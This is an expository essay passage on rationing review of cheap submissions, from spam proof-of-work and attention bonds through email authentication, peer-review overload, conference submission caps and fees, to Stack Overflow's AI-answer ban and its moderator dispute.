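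One of their puzzles uses square roots in remainder arithmetic. Finding a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23 takes some searching, but checking that 6 works takes one multiplication, since 36 is 23 plus 13. If 23 is replaced with a prime number of 1,024 binary digits, finding the answer takes about a thousand multiplications with known methods, while checking it still takes only one. In other puzzles, the gap between solving and checking times is adjustable. For example, solving might take ten seconds and checking a hundredth of a second.

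Adam Back independently invented a similar system, Hashcash, in 1997. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the date with a number, and feeds them into a function whose output looks random. It keeps changing the number until the output begins with the required count of zeros. Finding an output that begins with 20 binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. The recipient can check the result with one calculation.

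Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long the puzzle would have to take. They first considered a spammer who buys computers, each costing about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and who wants to earn another $1 a day from each. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents a message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return because a single mortgage lead was worth $50. At that price, a computer covers its cost and the spammer's pay by sending 2,000 messages a day. To limit it to that number, the puzzle must take 43.2 seconds per message.

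Spammers can also use hijacked computers. In January 2004 a single virus had infected between half a million and three million computers. If spammers controlled a million, each would have to send 47,000 messages a day to maintain the volume of spam at the time. Laurie and Clayton wanted to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail, compared with the 6% that the best commercial filters achieved. That would mean limiting each hijacked computer to 250 messages a day, with a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message. The owners would be unlikely to notice, since a computer can solve puzzles in the background while idle.

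The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists. At 346 seconds each, these would take nearly six hours of computing. A small firm that sent 300 invoices a day would need almost 29 hours of computing, more than one machine could supply in a day. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

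| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer uses a million stolen computers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Daily limit per machine | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Computing time per message | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average legitimate use | 8 times, allowing for slower computers | 4 times |
| Customers who sent more than that | 0.62% | 1.56% |

These shares are small, but they include the businesses that send the most legitimate mail. The daily totals also understate the problem, because many people send several messages at once when they switch on a computer. A spammer's machine can run all night, so the limit based on stolen machines comes to about 11 messages an hour, which Laurie and Clayton estimate would inconvenience 13% of customers. They had already exempted mailing lists, which account for about 40% of legitimate mail, because nobody could solve a separate puzzle for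 every subscriber.

The calculation for purchased computers depends heavily on the assumed price of 0.1 cents. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per message. At that rate, a spammer paying $1 a day for a machine would lose money if each message took more than about 0.7 seconds. Response rates might have been higher if postage had replaced the filters, but 43 seconds per message still looks excessive for such a campaign. The argument based on stolen machines is stronger because it does not depend on what a message earns, and stolen machines were plentiful. The eight intermediates in the Storm study alone dealt with 75,869 infected computers.

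### Replies to Laurie and Clayton

In a mailing-list exchange titled *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, Back (2004) objected that their calculations ignored systems that require proof of work only for messages to strangers. If a tenth of a person's 60 daily messages go to strangers, only six need a puzzle. Even at 346 seconds each, those six would take 35 minutes of computing, compared with nearly six hours for all 60. Laurie (2004) answered that the paper had tested proof of work alone, and that mixed systems might change the calculations but would bring many complications. Dwork and Naor's own proposal was a mixed system that let people exempt regular correspondents and let bulk senders pay an authorised agent who knew a mathematical shortcut to the puzzle.

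Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, proposed making the puzzle's difficulty depend on the sender's record. Newcomers and recently detected spammers would have to solve a harder puzzle than senders with a clean record. A hijacked computer would therefore get a harder puzzle soon after it began to send spam. CipherTrust, an anti-spam company cited by Liu, reported that 30% of email came from addresses it had not seen before and that more than 95% of this mail was malicious.

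Even so, up to 1.5% of all email was legitimate mail from new addresses. Spam made up about 85% of the total, so this was roughly a tenth of legitimate mail, and its senders would all have to solve the hard puzzle. Liu's system also has to detect spam before it can make a sender's puzzles harder. A provider that can detect spam could block the sender instead, so the puzzle is only useful for slowing down newcomers until they have a record.

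### Refundable attention bonds

Loder and colleagues proposed replacing computing time with money that the recipient can return. A stranger puts up a small bond to deliver a first message. After reading it, the recipient can keep or return the bond, and can add the sender to a list of people who no longer need one. Senders whose messages are welcome would therefore lose nothing. If every recipient kept a one-cent bond, the sender of a mailing like Storm's would lose about $124,000 for each sale of about $100.

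The bond resembles the refundable deposit for submissions, but each recipient sets the amount and can keep the money. In Loder and colleagues' model, the bond can do better than even a perfect filter. Suppose a message is worth 10 cents to the sender and reading it leaves the recipient 2 cents worse off. A filter that serves only the recipient would block the message, losing a net benefit of 8 cents. If the sender posted a five-cent bond and the recipient kept it, both would be better off.

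Recipients may, however, ask for too large a bond. Suppose the value of messages varies evenly, reading the average message leaves the recipient 2 cents worse off, and the most valuable message is worth 10 cents to its sender after the cost of sending. A bond of 2 cents then produces the greatest total benefit, but a recipient who always keeps bonds does best by asking for 6 cents. The higher bond deters some senders whose messages would have benefited the two parties overall. Loder and colleagues argue that recipients would sometimes return bonds out of self-interest, for example to show a sender that further messages are welcome. But someone could also pretend to be interested in a subject to collect bonds.

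In *Attention Bonds* (2008), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine considers handling the payments the main obstacle. PayPal then handled about 500,000 payments a day. Levine estimates that if even one email in a hundred carried a bond, the system would need about a thousand times that capacity. Recipients' banks would also have to check and reject the false bonds attached to spam, which would cost nearly as much as checking real ones. A $2 bond would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account.

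Lim (2008) points out in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers are also a problem for bonds. If a computer can post bonds automatically from its owner's account, whoever controls the computer can spend the owner's money, much as they could use the owner's processor to solve computing puzzles. A daily payment limit would reduce the loss, but a botnet could spread its messages over many accounts.

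Providers tried charging bulk senders directly. In 2006 Yahoo and AOL planned to offer them a paid route to the inbox. In BU Today's *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks*, Van Alstyne, one of the inventors of attention bonds, predicted that this would reduce fraudulent mail but increase unsolicited advertising. The fee would go to the provider rather than the recipient, so the provider would gain from selling access to the inbox. Goodmail, the company behind the scheme, closed in 2011.

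### Authentication and reputation

The system that prevailed combines block lists and filters with records of how senders behave. These records are of little use if anyone can forge a sender's name, so providers rely on three standards. Under SPF, a domain such as example.com publishes the addresses of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server attaches a cryptographic signature that receiving servers can check. DMARC connects these checks to the domain in the sender address that the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner tell providers what to do with mail that fails.

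A spammer can register a domain and sign its mail correctly, so authentication does not show that anyone wants a message. But it lets a provider link complaints to the right domain. Levine argued against attention bonds on this basis, saying that a payment system needs reliable authentication to send money to the right people, but once providers have that, they can use reputation to fight spam directly.

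Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use three authentication standards: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These bulk senders must keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%, and Google advises them to stay below 0.1%. Their marketing messages must also let people unsubscribe with one click. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. Microsoft began requiring authentication from bulk senders to its consumer accounts in May 2025, and in November 2025 Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules.

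A complaint limit makes senders do much of the screening. The sender knows who asked for a newsletter and can remove people who never open it, while a recipient can report it in a second. An established business has reason to be careful, because losing its reputation could keep its invoices and receipts, as well as its advertising, out of customers' inboxes. A new business has no good record yet and usually has to start with small mailings. As of 2026, the large providers still do not require ordinary senders to pay postage or post a bond.

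These rules apply whether a person or a program wrote the message. A ban on automated mail would have stopped password resets, delivery notices and bank alerts, which people want but no one writes individually. Providers could avoid that loss because they had evidence about senders that did not depend on how the messages were written.

### The effect of AI-written spam

Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers at Columbia University estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam Barracuda detected in April 2025. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate depends on a detector they trained using mail from before ChatGPT's release. AI has affected the volume of spam less than one might expect, because the Storm botnet could already produce millions of different messages without it, and spammers still need machines and domains that providers will accept mail from.

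However, AI can remove the differences in wording that filters use. In the Bayes example, "pharmacy" raised the probability of spam from 65% to 98.7% because it was 40 times as common in spam as in ordinary mail. If spammers used AI to match the wording of ordinary mail, the word would be equally common in both and the probability would stay at 65%. The filter would then have to rely on other evidence, such as the links in the message, the age of the domain and earlier complaints about it.

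Fraudulent messages written for a particular person are the larger danger. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports a test in which 101 volunteers were sent emails. An AI system researched some of them online and wrote to them without human help, and 54% of that group clicked the link. Emails from human experts achieved the same rate, while generic messages achieved 12%. Each group was small, and people who click a link don't necessarily lose money. But a fraudster who earns more per message can also afford more postage, so a price that would have stopped Storm's pharmacy mailings might not stop these.

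### Why review is harder than filtering

Email providers can judge each message because doing so costs them almost nothing. Suppose a wanted message is worth ten minutes of the recipient's time, each unwanted message delivered wastes five seconds, and the filter delivers 99.9% of wanted messages and 1% of unwanted ones. If running the filter is free, accepting mail from strangers breaks even when about one message in 12,000 is wanted. In the earlier illustration of a shared project, where a person spent an hour on each submission, the break-even share was about one in ten. Email can therefore stay open to strangers even when nearly everything they send is junk, while a software project with the same proportion of good submissions would spend more time reviewing them than the good ones were worth.

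A computing puzzle takes longer to solve than to check, but an agent can often produce a code change or mathematical argument in less time than it takes to check one. Automated tests and machine-checked proofs reduce the work of checking, but someone still has to decide whether the tests cover the important cases, or whether the proved theorem is the one people wanted.

Providers also have far more evidence about each sender than software projects have about each contributor. A company that has sent 10,000 messages can be judged by a complaint rate of 0.3%, but two patches from a newcomer are too few to give a useful rate. Projects that judge contributors by their records have only a handful of earlier submissions, each of which took a reviewer time to assess. An email recipient can report spam after reading only the subject line, and the filter can use that report to protect millions of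 other people from the same message. A maintainer can spend an hour finding the error in one patch, and this helps much less with the next patch, which may contain a different error.

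## Journals and conferences: submission fees, quick rejections and overloaded referees

Scholarly journals rationed reviewing time long before AI. An editor first skims each submission and can reject it without consulting anyone, which is called desk rejection. The editor sends the rest to referees, usually two or three unpaid researchers in the same field, who write reports and recommend a decision. Large machine-learning conferences follow a similar procedure with tens of thousands of papers at once.

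Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, assume three reports per paper and two hours per report. On that basis, reviewing for the 2026 NeurIPS conference took about 184,000 hours. If NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions, as it did the year before, reviewers spent about 24 hours for every paper accepted, including about 18 hours on papers that were rejected.

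Few journals use fees to limit submissions. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) reports that only 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge a submission fee, with a median fee of $125. Fees come to about 1% of what an acceptance is worth to an author, so they deter only authors who put their chance of acceptance below 1%. The leading economics journals instead became more selective. Submissions to the top five nearly doubled between 1990 and 2012, and their acceptance rate fell from about 15% to 6%.

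### Waiting as a price

In *The Review Process in Economics: Is It Too Fast?* (2005), Ofer Azar argued that slow decisions also deter authors from sending weak papers to strong journals, because they will probably wait for months, be rejected and have to start again elsewhere. Suppose that any author would accept a 20-month delay in exchange for guaranteed acceptance by a strong journal. An author with a 60% chance of acceptance would then wait up to 12 months for a decision, and one with a 10% chance would wait only two. Any response time between two and 12 months would deter the second author but not the first.

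Making authors wait is a more wasteful deterrent than charging them a fee, because a fee can pay referees, while a delay holds up good papers along with bad ones. Christopher Cotton's *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (2013) nevertheless gives journals a reason to use both, which is that authors differ in how much fees and delays burden them.

A hypothetical example shows how combining a fee with a delay can help. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 points to every author, and strong and weak papers again have 60% and 10% chances of acceptance. A journal must then impose a burden of more than 10 points to deter weak papers and less than 60 to keep strong ones. For well-funded researchers facing a tenure deadline, each $100 in fees is a burden of 1 point and each month of waiting is a burden of 8. For researchers with little money and no deadline, each $100 is 20 points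 and each month is 1.

A fee alone would have to exceed $1,000 to deter weak papers from well-funded researchers, a burden of 200 points for poorer ones. Deterring weak papers from the poorer researchers with a delay alone would take more than ten months, a burden of 80 points for the well-funded researchers, who have a deadline. Combining a $100 fee with a two-month wait creates a burden of 17 points for the well-funded group and 22 for the poorer one, which deters weak papers from both groups but not strong ones.

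Long review times probably deter fewer submissions once AI makes papers easy to produce. Someone who needs three publications a year can keep thirty papers under review and care little how long any one takes. A submission fee does not lose its effect this way, because the author pays it for every paper.

### How overload feeds itself

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a shortage of referees can make itself worse. In the model, an elite journal has a fixed number of places, and authors know roughly how good their papers are. Submitting has a cost c, which includes the delay before publishing somewhere less selective, and acceptance brings a reward v. Authors submit when their chance of acceptance exceeds c/v, so if the reward is five times the cost, they need a chance above 20%.

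The loop then runs as follows:

1. Submissions rise, perhaps because careers depend more on elite journals or because papers have become easier to write.
2. Editors ask their best referees to do more or turn to less qualified ones, and the reports become less accurate.
3. Less accurate reports give weak papers a better chance.
4. Authors who used to consider the journal out of reach find it worth a try, and submissions rise again.

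Suppose authors submit only when their chance of acceptance is above 20%, and referees accept 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. Bad papers are then not submitted. If tired referees accept 70% of good papers and 30% of bad ones, bad papers are submitted too, and if only one paper in five is good, submissions rise fivefold. The change is more gradual in Bergstrom and Gross's model because quality varies continuously and the journal raises its standard to keep within the number of papers it can publish. The loop amplifies a rise in submissions but doesn't necessarily make them grow without limit. It also prolongs a temporary surge, since referees' reports stay less accurate for a while and keep attracting speculative papers.

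Having more journals adds to referees' load because a rejected paper goes to another journal and takes up new referees. Bergstrom and Gross consider an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. Authors submit only if their papers deserve one of the available places, and they keep trying until a journal accepts. An author with a 20% chance of acceptance each time submits five times on average and gets four rejections before the paper is published. The rejections are still useful because they discourage everyone else from submitting.

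Desk rejection can reduce the load on referees. In Bergstrom and Gross's numerical example with one journal, readers, authors and referees are all better off when the editor rejects papers on a noisy first impression. When several journals share referees, a journal that requests a report gets the whole benefit, but the request also tires a referee whom the other journals need. Each journal therefore desk-rejects fewer papers than would be best for all of them together.

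Two experiments at NeurIPS show that refereeing is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two independent committees review the same sample of papers, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to these results, a paper from the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance, and one in the top 25% but below the top 10% has a 51% chance. Many authors therefore have good reason to submit papers that may well be rejected.

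The experiments give less support to the idea that heavier loads make reports less accurate. The committees agreed on about half of the accepted papers in both years, although the conference grew several times larger in between. Bergstrom and Gross assume a link between load and accuracy in their examples and do not estimate it. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT was released, so they cannot show whether growth since then has affected accuracy.

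### Submissions since ChatGPT

In *More Versus Better*, which *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes at length, Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues examined submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* from 2013 to early 2026. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate how much of each manuscript AI had written. Total submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. The number of manuscripts with at most 15% AI text fell, so all of the growth came from those with more. By February 2026 most submissions contained some AI writing, and the number with at least 70% had risen most strikingly.

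Standard readability scores changed little between 2013 and November 2022, then fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Manuscripts with more AI text tended to have longer words, more jargon and lower scores.

The study is a before-and-after comparison at a single journal, and Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that shorter backlogs or a better reputation could also have attracted submissions. Some authors who now write with AI would have submitted anyway, so the AI share of the text does not measure how many papers exist because of AI. Research can also be sound even when the prose is hard to read. The study is therefore better evidence that the journal's load grew than that the share of good submissions fell.

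The main machine-learning conferences have grown even faster. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The conference received 30,709 in 2026. ICML received more than 24,000 in 2026, over twice as many as the year before, according to *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and Arbuzov and colleagues report that the 2027 meeting looks set to receive more than 60,000.

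AI explains only part of the growth in submissions. Machine learning was expanding before AI could write a plausible paper, and some papers are counted in more than one conference's total because authors resubmit them after rejection.

### Referees who use AI

Referees use AI as well. *Flooded Zones Part 1* cites an analysis in which Pangram classed 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated. ICLR ran two detectors of its own on every review and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the referees, which reviews both had flagged. The area chairs then weighed the flag along with other signs of a poor review. The organisers did not want to penalise referees who had formed a sound judgement and used AI only to help with writing.

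In Hakobyan's model of authors, referees and editors, AI can lead to more reports but less information. A referee can decline an invitation, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI-written report. Suppose that accepting subtracts 3 points for deadlines and paperwork, and a convincing report adds 10 points of credit with the editor. Reading the paper subtracts from 0 to 10 points, depending on how conscientious the referee is. Without AI, people accept if the deduction for reading is less than 7 points. If these deductions are evenly spread, 70% accept and all of them read the paper.

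Suppose AI can write a report that earns some of the credit. Once that report earns more than 3 points, accepting without reading the paper is better than declining, so the 30% of referees who would have declined accept too. An editor who collects three reports then has, on average, 2.1 from people who read the paper. If AI reports improve until they earn 8 points, reading is worthwhile only for the fifth of referees for whom it is a burden of less than 2 points, and the average falls to 0.6. The editor has no trouble finding referees and may not notice the change.

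A detector that discarded half of the AI reports would leave the editor with 1.8 reports, and the share written by people who had read the paper would rise from 20% to 33%. The number of referees who read the paper would stay the same, because referees in Hakobyan's main model do not consider detection when they decide how much effort to make. If they expected a penalty, more of them might read the paper or decline to review it.

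When referees stop reading papers, authors benefit because they have less reason to spend time polishing them. Detection gives more weight to the referees who do read, so authors return to competing on polish. Hakobyan requires any reform to leave authors no worse off, so the model's editor accepts a larger share of papers when introducing detection. An editor who cared only about the journal's quality would not have to accept more papers.

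The model also assumes that an AI-written report contains no information about the paper, which is too pessimistic if AI can find real errors. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of 24,661 ICML submissions in which the rules on AI use in reviewing changed scores by only 0.002 points. Either AI made little difference or referees ignored the rules. Hakobyan's concern could still hold even if average scores are similar, because AI-written reports could be worse at separating good papers from bad.

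### Checks that authors can run too

A journal that cannot referee every paper can reject the rest or check them with an automated tool. Fourie compares these policies by the value of the journal's approval. Readers can see that a paper was approved, but not how. In the main example, experts review a random quarter of submissions and make no mistakes. Among the rest, the tool passes 75% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones.

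The value of approval depends on how much more likely an approved paper is to be good than an unapproved one. If 20% of submissions are good and the journal rejects everything it hasn't read, all of the approved papers and 16% of the unapproved ones are good, a gap of 84 percentage points. If the tool checks the unread papers instead, the figures are 58% and 5%, and the gap falls to 52 points. The tool produces the larger gap when more than 41% of submissions are good, because rejecting papers unread then puts many good ones in the unapproved group.

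This calculation assumes that authors cannot prepare for the tool. Fourie argues that anyone can pass a rule-based check, since an author can run the same software and fix whatever it flags. If this is easy enough, every paper the tool examines will pass. The table gives the gap in percentage points between approved and unapproved papers under Fourie's assumptions.

| Good share of submissions | Journal rejects unread papers | Tool checks unread papers | Every paper passes the tool |
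|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 84 | 52 | 25 |
| 60% | 47 | 64 | 67 |

When every paper can pass the tool, rejecting papers unread gives the more valuable approval if fewer than half of submissions are good. If only some authors prepare for the tool, the cost of passing it determines the value of approval. Suppose the journal charges nothing, the corrections cost $30 and a paper has a 75% chance of going to the tool. Approval is worth $30/0.75, or $40, however many flaws the tool can detect. If it were worth more, more authors would pay for the corrections and lower its value.

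Fourie assumes that the corrections leave a paper's real quality unchanged, but some checks lead to corrections that improve it. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR used software to look for references to publications that don't exist. An author who runs a similar program and replaces the invented references removes a real defect, though the paper may still be worthless. Similarly, a contributor who makes a patch pass a good set of tests has improved the patch.

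ICLR's check also took a lot of human work. The software often flagged real publications, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs reviewed the flagged references and programme chairs then checked them again, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. The organisers desk-rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references and let authors appeal.

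### Duties to review and penalties

Many conferences now require authors to review. Under ICLR's rules for 2026, every submission needed an author who would review at least three papers, and anyone on three or more submissions had to review at least six. If people in this second group did not finish their reviews, the organisers could desk-reject their papers. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews, about four per submission, so three per submission would have covered roughly three-quarters of the total.

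The drawback is that a duty to review penalizes declining without making careful reading any easier. In Hakobyan's model, this would lead people to hand the job to AI sooner. Suppose an author who refuses to review loses 2 points, because the conference might reject the author's own paper. An AI report then needs to earn only 1 point of credit, instead of 3, to be better than declining. Conferences therefore have to check the quality of compulsory reviews as well as count them.

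ICML also put authors' other papers at risk. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that submitting low-quality AI content or many small variations on one idea may lead to the rejection of every paper by any author of the offending one. A laboratory head with ten submissions could lose all ten over a paper that a student wrote carelessly. The threat works like a large deposit that requires no cash, and it gives senior researchers a reason to read the papers that carry their names. But one mistaken accusation could also lead to the rejection of work by many innocent co-authors.

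Some medical publishers instead refuse a type of study. Data from the American health survey NHANES are public, so an author can test one possible cause against one disease, write up the result and repeat with another pair. A 2025 study in *PLOS Biology* found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. PLOS and Frontiers were among the publishers that tightened their rules in response. Editors can recognise these papers without knowing whether AI wrote them, so authors gain nothing by hiding AI use. But such a rule can exclude the occasional sound study that fits the pattern.

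### Limits per author

ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions. If none of a paper's authors has published at a major machine-learning venue, each of them may submit only one such paper. The organisers reject excess papers at random, which gives authors a reason to choose their best ones before the deadline. CVPR, a computer vision conference, set a cap of 25. The public administration journal JPART (2026) began piloting a cap in July 2026 and attributed its rise in submissions largely to generative AI.

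ICLR reports that the cap of 20 papers would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors in 2026, and that no author had more than 20 accepted. The organisers think a much lower limit would have been defensible, but they worried about junior researchers who cannot control how many papers their supervisors join. The rule for new authors matters more. In 2026 about 20% of submissions had no author who was qualified to review, and about 40% of these came from people with more than one such paper, so the rule could have applied to at most 8% of that year's submissions.

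Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule for new authors and two stricter limits. One requires every paper to have an author with a past acceptance, and the other lets each lead author submit only the two papers they consider best.

| Limit | Papers it keeps out | Reviewing hours per paper written | Share of the best 3% of papers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 6.0 | 91% |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 3.6% | 5.8 | 89% |
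| Past acceptance required | 9.8% | 5.4 | 84% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24.4% | 4.5 | 89% |

In the simulation, the newest authors are 29% of the pool but are lead authors on 76% of the papers that ICLR's rule keeps out. Those papers are about as good as the ones it lets in, because refereeing is noisy and a past acceptance is therefore a poor guide to ability. The limit of two papers saves far more time than ICLR's rule, and the papers it keeps out are worse on average because authors choose which ones to drop.

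The simulation probably underestimates how well ICLR's rule selects, because it assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else and leaves out low-effort submissions. At ICLR 2026, the organisers desk-rejected a quarter of the papers that lacked a qualified reviewer and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by members of the programme committee. They also noted that many papers in this group were excellent. A newcomer can escape the limit by adding an established researcher who did no work on the paper as a coauthor, and ICLR admits that its rule encourages this.

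Arbuzov and colleagues would rather change how conferences judge papers. An AI check would first remove a fifth of submissions. Authors would then rank short summaries of each other's papers in sets of ten, and only the top 30% of submissions would receive three full reviews. In simulation, this process takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6. It accepts 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the present system.

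This depends on how well people can judge a paper from its summary, which nobody has measured for conference papers. But even if judgements of the summaries are three times as noisy as full reviews, the conference still accepts 85.8% of those papers. Deliberate exaggeration may be a bigger problem. An agent can write an impressive summary of results that do not hold up, and each such paper among the finalists takes about six hours to review. The simulation includes neither dishonest summaries nor authors who rank their rivals low.

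### Fees and authors who cannot pay

IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a $100 fee for each paper submitted to the AI conference in 2026. The organisers waive the fee if none of the paper's authors appears on another submission. All the money supports reviewers. IJCAI's *Principles of Peer Review and Recognition* offer a full or partial waiver of the conference registration fee to reviewers who do their job properly and on time. If a paper takes six hours to review, the fee comes to about $17 per hour of reviewing.

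Paying referees could weaken the overload loop even if the submission fee deterred nobody. Bergstrom and Gross point out that journals that rely on volunteers cannot raise wages when labour is scarce, as employers normally can. In recent trials, modest payments made reviewing faster, at least in the short run. But people who used to review out of duty may start to compare the payment with the value of their time and decline.

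Bergstrom and Gross object that fees tend to favor authors whose institutions can pay. A researcher without a grant might have to pay $100 personally, an amount a well-funded laboratory would hardly notice. They also suspect that a journal would suffer if it raised its fee alone, because the strongest authors, who have little to fear from competition, would go elsewhere, while weaker authors would be drawn by the better odds of acceptance. If this conjecture is right, it helps explain why fees have stayed so low.

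A journal can waive the fee for poorer authors, but it then has to decide who qualifies, and those authors face no financial deterrent. IJCAI-ECAI avoids both problems by letting anyone submit one paper for free, without proof of hardship, and charging people who submit more. But a student with one paper must still pay if their supervisor appears on another.

Refunding the fee on acceptance reduces the burden on authors who submit good work, but they must still pay up front. A journal could avoid this by billing authors only after a rejection and refusing further submissions until they paid. Authors who did not plan to return could ignore the bill, so the journal would need to share its list of debts with other journals or hold co-authors responsible.

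## Stack Overflow and Clarkesworld: enforcing a ban on text that looks human

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT-generated text five days after the chatbot's release. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, closed to all submissions in February 2023 because AI-written stories were about to outnumber the rest. It reopened a month later with a new way to enforce its ban on AI-written stories. Both bans were still in force in 2026. Stack Overflow and Clarkesworld have to work out whether someone used AI to write a text that may look human, whereas a medical publisher that refuses a type of study can tell from the paper itself whether it is that type.

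### Stack Overflow's reasons

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 5 December, Stack Overflow's moderators, volunteers who can delete posts and suspend users, had announced a temporary ban. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still gives their reasons. People were posting thousands of ChatGPT answers that looked plausible but were often wrong, and finding the errors often took close reading by an expert. Moderators could not check so many posts, so they decided to act against the people who posted them. Anyone they believe has used AI faces sanctions, even for a post that would otherwise be acceptable. The ban also covers using AI to reword one's own answer.

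Early research supported the moderators. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the site. Participants in a user test overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so the policy's claim that AI answers are too rarely correct is much weaker now. Stack Overflow also says in its help pages that people who ask questions expect a human to have written and checked the answer, a reason that would still apply if AI made no more mistakes than people do.

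### The 2023 instruction and the strike

At first, moderators could go straight to a 30-day suspension. On 29 May, Stack Exchange (2023), the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites, withdrew this power and told moderators to stop suspending people for AI use in general. It had tested AI detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release, so any accusation would be false, and the detectors flagged 32% of them. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced the rate only to about 12%.

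The company also saw signs of bias against people who write in a second language. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. One user objected that ChatGPT might be more popular in some countries. The suspension figures cannot rule this out, because they do not separate mistaken suspensions from correct ones.

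From then on, moderators could enforce the ban only when a user freely admitted to using AI. Obvious leftovers in the text, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers, but that required judging the answers, which they had introduced the ban to avoid.

Some moderators replied that they did not rely mainly on detectors. If so, the 32% error rate is weak evidence about their own judgement. Stack Exchange also pointed to the suspension rate among frequent answerers, which had risen from about 0.4% to 6.6%. If all those suspensions were correct, people must have been posting at least 330 AI answers a week on Stack Overflow, but the company estimated the real number at under 100. If that estimate was right, many of the suspended users were innocent.

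Moderators went on strike in June. The company said that 22% of moderators took part (IT Brew, *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023). An organiser said that these 127 people made up most or all of the busiest moderation teams. The dispute was only partly about AI. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) traces it to older grievances, including a 2019 incident that damaged trust in the company and a shift from shared to unilateral decisions.

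The two sides settled in August. Under the terms Stack Exchange published, moderators may remove a post for one strong indicator of AI use or several weaker ones. A strong indicator is something that does not occur in human writing. Moderators and experienced users propose indicators, and company staff must approve each one. The list is secret so that people cannot use it to avoid detection, but the secrecy also makes it harder to contest an accusation. Moderators must warn users before suspending them.

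### What the ban did to the site

Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Most of this fall probably has little to do with the ban, because programmers can now ask an AI instead. The ban's effect is hard to isolate because the ban began only five days after ChatGPT's release.

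*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and with two mathematics sites, for which ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to these sites, and the drop reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The study attributes the drop to ChatGPT, but its estimate would also include any effect of the ban.

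*Unraveling the Impact* studies the ban's effects by comparing Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex than the forum's and received more upvotes. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer newcomers seem to have contributed. ChatGPT, rather than the ban, may have caused the drop in posts if it drew more people away from Stack Overflow than from Reddit. There is stronger evidence that the ban changed the answers, because in an experiment with 440 participants, people made more effort to show their knowledge when the rules restricted AI.

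Two studies of bans across the Stack Exchange sites disagree about how bans affected the number of questions. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, found that bans increased it. *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found that bans reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers. It suggests that human answers replaced some of the AI ones and were even worse on average. Both studies found that bans made it harder to get a question resolved. Ma and colleagues saw effects only on sites outside science and technology, so their results don't show that the ban helped or harmed Stack Overflow.

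The site now has far fewer posts to check, which weakens the original argument about volume, but it may also have fewer people able to check them. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

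### Clarkesworld's second queue

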